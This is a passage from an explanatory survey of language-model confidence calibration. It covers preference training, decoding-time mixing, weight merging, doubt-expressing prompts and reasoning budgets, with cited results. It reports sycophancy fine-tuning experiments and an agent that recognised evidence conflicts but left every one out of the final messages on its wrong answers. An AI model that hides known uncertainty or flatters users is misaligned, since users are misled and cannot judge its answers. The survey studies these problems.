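| Tulu 3 8B | 0.064 | 2.13 → 3.12 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.094 | 1.95 → 3.14 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

Most of the change was sharpening, meaning that the gaps between logits grew while the ranking of answers by confidence stayed nearly the same. Temperature scaling could therefore undo almost all of the change. For OLMo 3, the fitted temperature rose by a factor of 1.6, as it would if every gap had grown by about 60%.

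The KL solution suggests one way this could happen. If the reward tends to be higher for responses the reference model already finds likely, for example r = a × log π_ref where a > 0, the solution is π_ref raised to the power 1 + a/β. This is the reference model at a lower temperature, and a smaller β lowers the temperature further. Moon didn't vary β, so this remains a possible explanation. The evidence for Tulu 3 is also weaker than the table suggests, because the option letters held at least half of the probability at both stages on only 125 of its 500 questions.

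Free-text answers became more confident too. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 22,267 trivia questions at each stage of the Tulu 3 training process. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base model, trained only to predict text, made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

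Confident right answers also became more common, but more slowly than confident wrong ones, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% in the base model to 13% in the final model. The number of confident wrong answers had already quadrupled during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, so no choice of β could have prevented that part of the rise.

Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after tuning. The direction of this increase is more reliable than its exact size, because one of their tables shows accuracy falling after instruction tuning and another shows it rising for the same models.

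The same paper tests β directly. When Mistral-7B was trained with β at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, it made 1,595, 1,630 and 1,701 confident errors, respectively. Quartering β therefore increased confident errors by only 7%, and it raised ECE by about 0.02. Training for eight passes over the data instead of one increased confident errors from 1,630 to 2,409.

The training method helps explain why β mattered so little. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimizes

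−log σ(β × Δ)

where σ is the logistic function and Δ is how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If the data showed people choosing a confident phrasing 73% of the time and the hedged one 27% of the time, the loss would be lowest at Δ = 1/β, which matches the worked example. But if a pair appears with only one label, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows. Huang and colleagues prove that its gradient never reaches zero at any finite Δ, so longer training can keep increasing confidence whatever the value of β. When they capped the margin, eight passes produced 1,559 confident errors instead of 2,409.

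Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a deliberately bad reward that gave points for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and a bonus for confident wording, with β fixed at 0.1. After 750 training steps, ECE on 1,000 exam questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

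Matrix scaling, a more flexible version of temperature scaling, reduced the sycophantic model's ECE to 0.042, while a model fine-tuned on ordinary trivia reached 0.037. Sahoo interprets the difference as damage that rescaling can't repair, but the original model ended higher, at 0.060, so that interpretation is weak. The KL penalty may have protected calibration, or the training may have been too mild to harm it. We can't tell which, because the experiment used only one value of β.

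### Decoding-time realignment

Finding the best β by retraining is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced a way to imitate other values with two existing models, the reference model and one "aligned" model trained with a known β. Rearranging the solution for the aligned model, π_β, recovers its reward:

r(x, y) / β = log(π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + log Z(x)

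Training with β/λ instead of β would multiply the reward term by λ. Substituting the recovered reward gives

π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) × π_β(y|x)^λ

The reward has disappeared from the formula, and so has Z(x), which is the same for every response to a given request. In the worked example, the aligned model trained at β = 0.5 uses the confident phrasing 88% of the time. The mixture can move that figure in either direction:

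| λ | Equivalent β | Confident phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite (the reference model) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 (the aligned model) | 88% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 98% |

Setting λ between 0 and 1 moves the output back towards the reference model, while setting it above 1 pushes the output further in the direction that preference training moved it.

The exact mixture requires a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach for ordinary text. Liu and colleagues therefore mix one token at a time. Both models process the text so far, and the software draws the next token from

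softmax(λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits)

This is an approximation because it doesn't account for differences between the models' predictions for later tokens. Suppose both models start with A or B equally often, and A has only one possible ending. B has two, with probabilities of 50/50 under the reference model and 90/10 under the aligned model. At λ = 0.5, the token-by-token version starts with A 50% of the time, but the exact mixture does so 53% of the time because the models' predictions are identical after A and differ after B.

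Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for decoding.

Mixing can change which token is most likely, but temperature can't. If the aligned model gives a confident word 60% and a hedge 40%, while the reference model gives them 20% and 80%, the mixture at λ = 0.5 gives the confident word 38% and the hedge 62%.

To check the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained separate summarization models at several values of β, all based on T5-Large, an older Google model. They used another model to evaluate the summaries. The mixtures generally performed much like the retrained models, even when λ was above 1. The tests measured preferences between summaries, not confidence.

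Moving back toward the reference model doesn't always make a model more cautious, as a demonstration with Google's PaLM 2 shows. The model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything, which preference training had rewarded. At λ = 0.011, close to the reference model, it invented a claim about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 it kept to the arguments, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and became partly incoherent.

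### Merging the weights

A cheaper alternative is to average the weights of the two models and run the result as one model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested this as a way to recover calibration. In its simplest form,

merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × instruction-tuned weights

Their main experiments used a spherical version of this average. Its λ plays a similar role to the λ in decoding-time realignment, but averaging weights isn't the same as mixing output distributions, so the derivation of β/λ doesn't apply. The results for Gemma-3-12B show what each step back towards the base model improved and what it made worse.

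| λ | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | ECE on MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed | Toxicity safety score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The merge at 0.5 was more accurate than either parent and had half the ECE of the instruction-tuned model. Temperature scaling could also have lowered ECE, but it wouldn't have improved accuracy. The merged model still had a large ECE (0.265) and followed far fewer instructions.

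The safety score fell most in the first step away from the instruction-tuned model, from 86.4 to 58.2 at λ = 0.9, while ECE fell by only about a fifth. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score fell similarly, from 82.8 to 58.1. A developer who merged slightly to improve calibration could lose much of the safety training and not notice unless they tested for it.

Llama-3.1-8B had a better trade-off between calibration and accuracy. At λ = 0.9, its ECE on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.074, and its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.0%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, so these results don't show whether merging improves the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Extrapolating the weights failed badly. As λ rose from 1.1 to 2.0, the share of instructions followed fell from 75% to 10%.

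### The reference model's habits, good and bad

None of the experiments above that varied β, λ or the merging weight measured how often a model declined to answer or how it responded to an objection, so the effect of these settings on abstention and revision can only be inferred. Mathematically, setting λ below 1 weakens everything preference training changed, including changes that made the model more cautious.

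Suppose preference training raised the probability of "I don't know" on some question from 2% to 20%. Mixing the two models at λ = 0.5 lowers it to 7%, while λ = 2 raises it to 75%. If preference training had instead made the model less likely to abstain, λ = 0.5 would make abstaining more likely and λ = 2 would make it less likely. The mixing rule doesn't depend on whether the model's answer would have been correct.

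In Moon's checkpoints, preference training made all four models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. It also improved their scores on a short-answer test that penalized wrong answers and allowed abstention, though they stayed below the score for always abstaining. Moving these models back towards their earlier checkpoints might reduce the overconfidence but also lose the improvement on the short-answer test.

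The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. The supervised checkpoints in that comparison needed fitted temperatures of about 1.5 to 2.2, so they were overconfident before preference training began, and mixing back toward them would keep that overconfidence. A base model may be much better calibrated, as Gemma's was, but mixing toward it also weakens instruction-following and safety behaviour.

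A larger β during training doesn't guarantee sensible abstention either. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) concerns training in which both the reward and the KL penalty stop correcting the model. This can happen even in a simple case with two options, answering and abstaining. If q is the probability of abstaining and training adjusts the difference between the two logits, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty are both multiplied by q(1 − q). That factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but about 0.001 at q = 0.999, so a model that abstains on nearly everything gets almost no correction from either.

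It is even harder to predict whether moving back toward the reference model would make a model better at revising its answers. If preference training taught the model to give in to users, setting λ below 1 should make it give in less often without evidence, but it could equally remove a learned habit of correcting errors when a user supplies evidence. A direct test would measure both behaviors, along with accuracy, at several values of λ.

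## System prompts and instructions to express doubt

An instruction such as "tell me when you are unsure" requires only a text box, unlike mixing two models' outputs. A developer can put the instruction in the system prompt, which the software places before the user's first message. The model processes it as part of the preceding text, so it affects the probability of every later token.

An instruction to express doubt is the same for every question, so it gives the model no new information about which answers are wrong. It can still make hedges more useful. Suppose a model hedges on 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and the instruction multiplies the odds of a hedge by the same factor on every question.

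| Odds of a hedge multiplied by | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no instruction) | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 10 | 71% | 34% | 37 points |
| 100 | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

The model already tended to hedge more when it was wrong, and a moderate push towards doubt makes that tendency show more in the text. A strong push makes it hedge on almost everything. If the model had no such tendency, no push of any strength would make it hedge more on wrong answers than on right ones.

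Instructions about doubt can tell the model to use a cautious or confident tone, state its confidence as a number, or consider alternatives before it answers. The last kind is the most likely to change the answer itself, because the text the model writes about the alternatives becomes part of its context.

### Telling a model how to sound

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate how many they would get right. All three models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, but their accuracy barely changed. Opening a system prompt with "you are a leading cardiologist" may therefore make a model more confident without making its answers about cardiology more accurate.

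Prompting a model to express doubt doesn't guarantee that its doubtful answers will be less accurate than its confident ones. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages, using worked examples to make them attach a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" to each answer. Both Llama models were about equally accurate whether the phrase was weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, but 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong.

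A blunt instruction worked better in one test in *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025). When GPT-3.5 counted objects with an ordinary prompt, the answers it gave with 100% confidence were right only half the time. When it was told to "assign low confidence to most of your answers", its answers with 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those with 10% confidence were right about 10% of the time.

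The instruction improved AUROC as well as calibration. Lowering every confidence figure by the same amount couldn't have raised AUROC. With the ordinary prompt, AUROC was 0.503, close to chance, because nearly every answer had the same stated confidence. The instruction moved the figures away from 100% and lowered them more for wrong answers than for right ones. This result comes from one dataset and one old model, but it shows that an instruction about tone can sometimes reveal information that the default wording hides.

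### Asking for a number

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probability in a puzzle game. A human helper sees a target pattern and describes a piece, and an AI worker picks one of 24 similar-looking pieces and places it. GPT-4.1 made 554 placements and got 53% right. The researchers measured the probability of the token naming the chosen piece, and separately asked the model to state a probability for each available piece.

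| Confidence in the placed piece | Average | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.442 | 0.644 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 53% | 0.157 | 0.623 |
| Stated probability | 55% | 0.152 | 0.648 |

Asking for probabilities improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling did, without needing labelled answers. The raw probabilities were so extreme that the fitted temperature was 16.5. But asking for probabilities didn't make the model noticeably better at telling right placements from wrong ones, since the differences in AUROC were not statistically significant.

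The stated probabilities also reflected some causes of error but not others. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all made more errors and spread their stated probabilities over more pieces as instructions became vaguer. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the target, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% but the spread barely changed. The models often put most of their probability on one piece instead of dividing it among the look-alikes, and asking for a number can't reveal uncertainty that isn't represented in the model's computation.

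It also matters whether the model answers the question first. Xu and colleagues showed models ten multiple-choice questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. They collected the answers with a separate prompt. Compared with asking for an answer and its confidence together, this lowered average ECE from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.27 to 0.14 for Llama-3-70B. (These averages come from the paper's results for each subject, because its summary column swaps some of the GPT-4o and Claude figures.)

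Most of the gain came from hard questions. On easy ones, the models became underconfident. Llama answered 90% of college biology questions correctly with either method, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.171 when it estimated its score in advance.

On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4o averaged 87% confidence and 31% accuracy with the ordinary prompt, and 25% confidence and 36% accuracy with the separate prompt. The paper gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 for the separate prompt, which can't be right because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 0.11.

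An estimate that seven out of ten answers are correct also doesn't show which three are wrong. The method could help a developer decide which batches of work to check, but not which answers within a batch to withhold.

### Combining five framings

Zhou and colleagues' full method uses the effect of tone as a source of information. It asks each question under five framings, from "very cautious" through the ordinary prompt to "very confident", and collects five answers and five stated confidences. It then calculates

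c = μ × κ_ans × κ_conf, where κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the mean of the five confidences and σ is their standard deviation. κ_ans is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. If the confidence changes a lot with the framing, σ is large and the combined score c falls. Three invented cases show the effect.

| Stated confidences | Matching answers | Mean | κ_conf | Combined score |
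|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 90, 95, 100% | 5 of 5 | 83% | 0.84 | 70% |
| 60, 70, 90, 95, 100% | 3 of 5 | 83% | 0.84 | 42% |
| 10, 40, 90, 95, 100% | 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.65 | 44% |

The method also uses the combined score to choose which of the five answers to return. When the score is low relative to the five stated confidences, the method returns an answer from one of the more cautious framings.

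Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 on seven datasets. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, average ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.072 and average AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.811.

Some of that gain comes simply from asking five times. Zhou and colleagues compared average AUROC on five of the datasets with that of a baseline that repeats the same prompt five times and measures agreement.

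| Model, reasoning step by step | Asked once | Same prompt five times | Five framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.564 | 0.730 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.565 | 0.652 | 0.745 |

Repetition accounts for nearly all of the improvement for GPT-3.5, while the framings account for about half of it for Llama. Using the framings takes five model calls per question, the same as plain repetition.

The combined score can't exceed the mean of the five confidences, because both multipliers are at most 1. This helps when a model is overconfident but can worsen calibration in other cases. On business ethics questions answered without step-by-step reasoning, Llama's ECE rose from 0.150 to 0.265, even though its AUROC improved from 0.423 to 0.629.

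### What a model's hedges stand for

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan used the system prompt to request short answers with at most one hedge per sentence when the model was uncertain.

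For each sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's intrinsic confidence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given phrase. If "I think" appeared in four sentences with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its value would be 0.75. This method measures agreement across samples, so an error the model repeats still scores high.

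The values were fairly stable within a dataset but less so between datasets. For GPT-5, a phrase's value differed from the intrinsic confidence of new sentences by an average of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. For several models, a phrase tended to have a higher value on datasets where the model was more accurate. A model's "probably" may therefore not mean the same on harder questions as it does on trivia.

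Models mostly ranked the phrases in a similar order on every dataset, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Liu and Cohan also tried a "metacognitive" system prompt, which tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and has privileged access to internal signals of it. The prompt comes from *MetaFaith* (2025), which borrows from psychology the idea of metacognition, the awareness and regulation of one's own thinking. Earlier work had found that such prompts make a model's hedges, as human readers interpret them, better match its intrinsic confidence. Liu and Cohan measured how much the values of a model's different phrases varied by dividing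 their standard deviation by their mean.

| Model | Ordinary system prompt | Metacognitive system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The phrases became harder to tell apart in all four models. This may be because the prompt led the models to use more near-synonyms, which would reduce the spread without making any single phrase less informative. Either way, telling a model that it has good access to its own uncertainty did not make its choice of hedge more precise.

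A hedge can also use information that the instruction doesn't supply. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared a prompt that only asks for hedging with a system that first estimates how likely the answer is to be right. They fitted the estimate to questions with known answers. The system looks up phrases that readers would associate with the estimated probability, and a model rewrites the answer with them. Averaged over five open models and three datasets, the rewritten answers were better calibrated than those from the hedging prompt and kept more of the original content.

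The comparison gives the rewriting system an advantage, because it had labelled answers to learn from and, in its strongest version, 20 samples per question. It also used three small language models in place of human readers. Still, it suggests that the hedging prompt is weak partly because it lacks a good signal, not only because of its choice of words. When Yeh and colleagues gave the rewriting model the calibrated estimate but no list of phrases, its wording followed the estimate less closely.

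### One clause in an agent's system prompt

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Its user often reads only the final message, so doubt that arises during the work can easily go unseen. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding one clause to the instructions could keep that doubt visible.

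They used questions from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three benchmarks that require research over several steps. For each model, they selected questions that it answered wrongly without tools and whose wrong answer it stood by when asked again. An agent that then finds good evidence will find it in conflict with the model's own belief. Other questions from the same benchmarks served as controls. GPT-5 judged the agents' behaviour on three measures:

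- Identify: whether the agent names a specific conflict or missing fact before its final message. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that were conflict questions with the share of conflict questions that were flagged.
- Solve: among the runs in which the agent noticed a gap, the share in which it then made another tool call, never repeated an identical call and finished within the limit of 50 steps.
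- Escalate: among the conflict questions the agent got wrong, the share in which its final message acknowledges a specific uncertainty.

Without the added clause, agents sometimes noticed a conflict without reporting it. On BrowseComp, Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90.0% on Identify but 0.0% on Escalate. It recognised most of the conflicts and mentioned none of them in the final messages that accompanied its wrong answers.

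The added clause asks the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, to name what disagrees with what, and to report any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. It says that "expressing uncertainty honestly is not a failure here", but the agent must still give an answer. The clause therefore combines an instruction about wording with one to consider alternatives. The table shows results on conflict questions before and after Sun and colleagues added the clause.

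| Agent's model and benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MoNaCo | 261 | 30.1% → 23.2% | 1.6% → 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MoNaCo | 190 | 8.3% → 3.7% | 13.9% → 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MoNaCo | 115 | 26.9% → 25.9% | 16.7% → 44.9% |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp | 51 | 29.4% → 23.5% | about 3% → 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 116 | 55.2% → 56.0% | 0.0% → 3.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, BrowseComp | 940 | 8.3% → 7.0% | 41.0% → 47.3% |

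Sun and colleagues conclude that most configurations traded accuracy for escalation. The trade is clearest on MoNaCo, where accuracy fell for all five agents. Across all three benchmarks, accuracy on conflict questions fell in nine of 15 cases, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Some of these cases involve very few questions. Claude's Escalate score on GAIA dropped from 50% to 0%, but there were only 11 questions, and Claude had got two of them wrong in the original run. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the two runs were statistically significant.

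For GPT-5 on MoNaCo, adding the clause may well be worth the loss of accuracy. About 69% of its original answers were wrong and carried no warning. With the clause, that share fell to about 30%, while accuracy fell by seven points. These figures are estimates, because MoNaCo gives partial credit for numerical answers. A user who checks every warning would probably prefer the agent with the clause.

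But that depends on how often the agent also warns about right answers, which Escalate doesn't measure. An agent that added a doubt to every answer would score 100%. The judge counted a warning only if the final message named a specific disagreement or alternative, so a general disclaimer such as "please verify" did not count. This makes it less likely that the agents were just adding stock phrases, but an agent can mention a real disagreement between sources even when its answer is right.

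With the clause, Claude's Identify score, which takes the control questions into account, rose from 33.7% to 46.1% on MoNaCo but fell from 90.0% to 62.5% on BrowseComp.

The cause of the lower accuracy is also unclear. GPT-5's accuracy on MoNaCo's control questions fell too, from 50.2% to 37.3%, so the drop was not limited to conflicts with a confident false belief. An agent that looks for a different conclusion may sometimes abandon a correct one.

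### What hedges do to readers

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help people reject wrong answers. They showed recorded moves from the puzzle game to 210 people in the UK. Each participant took the helper's role and chose whether to accept a placement, undo it, ask about it or give a more specific instruction. GPT-4.1 was the worker, and only about 36% of its placements in this set were right.

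| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, plus hedges on some wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, plus hedges where the model's stated probabilities were spread out | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

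With only the original message, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably, even though it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. A developer might therefore do better to first instruct a model to describe exactly what it did.

In the third condition, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges only on wrong placements. Acceptance of those placements fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. No deployed system could place hedges this way, because it would need the correct answers.

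The fourth condition used the model's own uncertainty instead. Acceptance of wrong placements that received a hedge fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of right placements that received one fell from 87% to 49%, but this drop is only suggestive because it comes from 13 placements. A hedge appears to lower trust whether or not the answer is right.

The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors in this set. Of the 42 placements with a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. This result is a reason to be wary of badly placed hedges, but hedging could be more helpful in a model whose uncertainty better predicted its errors.

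Readers also interpret hedges differently across languages. Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual participants hard geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o also hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, than in English, where about 4% were. An instruction to hedge that makes English-speaking users suitably careful may therefore have less effect on Japanese speakers, even if the model follows it equally well in both languages.

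## Reasoning length and doubt inside the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long draft before it answers, with markers showing where the thinking starts and ends. Hedges often appear in this draft and affect what the model writes next. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then writes "Wait". It is likely to check the result next (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408). Researchers call this return to an earlier step backtracking. If the model had written "So" instead, it would probably have carried on with 398.

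### How a thinking budget works

A thinking budget sets how many tokens the model can use for the draft. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) enforce the budget as both a maximum and a minimum. When the draft reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker that ends thinking, and the model has to answer from the draft so far. If the model produces that marker early, the software replaces it with "Wait" and the model continues thinking.

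Another round of checking improves accuracy if the model fixes more answers than it spoils. Suppose each round corrects 20% of wrong answers and abandons 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 70% accuracy rises to 72.5% after one round, but one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. If the rates stayed the same over many rounds, both would approach 80%, which is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05). Checking also adds text that supports the current answer, which could raise the model's confidence whether or not the answer is right.

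### Does more reasoning make confidence more accurate?

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme tested a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's output) and s1, a model of similar size, on 30 competition mathematics problems, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. They measured confidence by the token probability of the final answer. As the budget grew, the DeepSeek model's average confidence in its correct answers rose, even though it solved more problems. But among answers above a high confidence cut-off, accuracy sometimes fell with a larger budget, so some wrong answers must have crossed the cut-off too.

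The best evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. This count may be unreliable because the paper prints identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode on all six datasets, which is probably a copying error.

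Other pairs show the same pattern. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.721 against 0.643). Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the improvement.

Yoon and colleagues then tested which parts of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's drafts mattered. They used GPT-4.1 to remove the hedges or the backtracking, then had the model read the edited draft and state its confidence again. The table gives the results on trivia questions.

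| Draft the model read | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the closing passage that assesses confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No draft | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the hedges, the model became overconfident but ranked its answers better. It stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers at 95% were mostly right. The hedges therefore seem to have lowered its stated confidence without improving the ranking. Removing the backtracking made calibration and ranking worse. That edit kept only the parts of the draft that supported the final answer, and such a one-sided argument would make almost any reader more confident.

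Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to finished drafts and let the models continue, but the extra reasoning did not consistently improve calibration. Reasoning models also still avoid stating low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to a set of mathematics problems.

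In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached a more negative conclusion using a different task. Reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attach a confidence level to many statements, from "low" to "very high". The researchers removed these labels from 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to restore them, varying its thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

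Accuracy was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the early gain could be chance. The model's bias changed more clearly. On a numerical version of the scale, its average label was 6% above the experts' average with no thinking and 21.3% above it with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, judging how confident experts were that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

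This task tests whether a model can match experts' confidence in a claim, which differs from judging its own answers. A model can be quite sure that experts rated a claim "low confidence". The result suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated scientific certainty more when it reasoned for longer, but it doesn't show that the model became more overconfident about its own answers.

Letting the model search the web raised accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints the label right after the statement, so the model may often have just found the answer there.

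There is little other good evidence that long reasoning causes overconfidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that it can, but they used only 47 trick questions. They also report an ECE of 0.015 for Llama-3.1-8B and overconfidence of more than 25 points, which cannot both be correct.

### Answers the model would have given anyway

If a model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts reasoning, the doubts it writes while reasoning can have little effect on that answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested for this in the 32-billion-parameter version of their forecasting model. They gave it an empty thinking block, which forced it to answer immediately, and compared those answers with its normal answers to the same questions.

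The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. Stated confidence barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led the model to the correct answer in only 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%. On two sets of questions from another news source, the match fell to 64% and 56%, so the reasoning was not always irrelevant.

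Forecasting may be a special case, because the model either finds the answer in the news articles it receives or has to guess. In mathematics, accuracy depends heavily on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, found that Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 81% to 25% when a prompt made it skip its thinking.

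Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right. The probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence for all three models tested on forecasting questions.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
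| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes had an advantage because they learned from thousands of answers with known outcomes. For the 8B forecaster, the probe ranked answers no better than stated confidence did, so rescaling the stated figures might have closed much of the gap. The GLM-4.5-Air probe did rank answers better than stated confidence, and rescaling can't improve ranking. The difference for GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer statistically significant once Sarfati and colleagues excluded drafts that gave away the answer.

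A test on competition mathematics supports this interpretation. It used a Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to state calibrated confidence. After rescaling, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe had the highest AUROC of all the measures they tried.

In the 8B forecaster, a probe on the activations from before any reasoning had an AUROC of about 0.76. Much of the information about whether the forecast would be right was therefore present before the model began its draft.

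### Adding, banning and steering doubt

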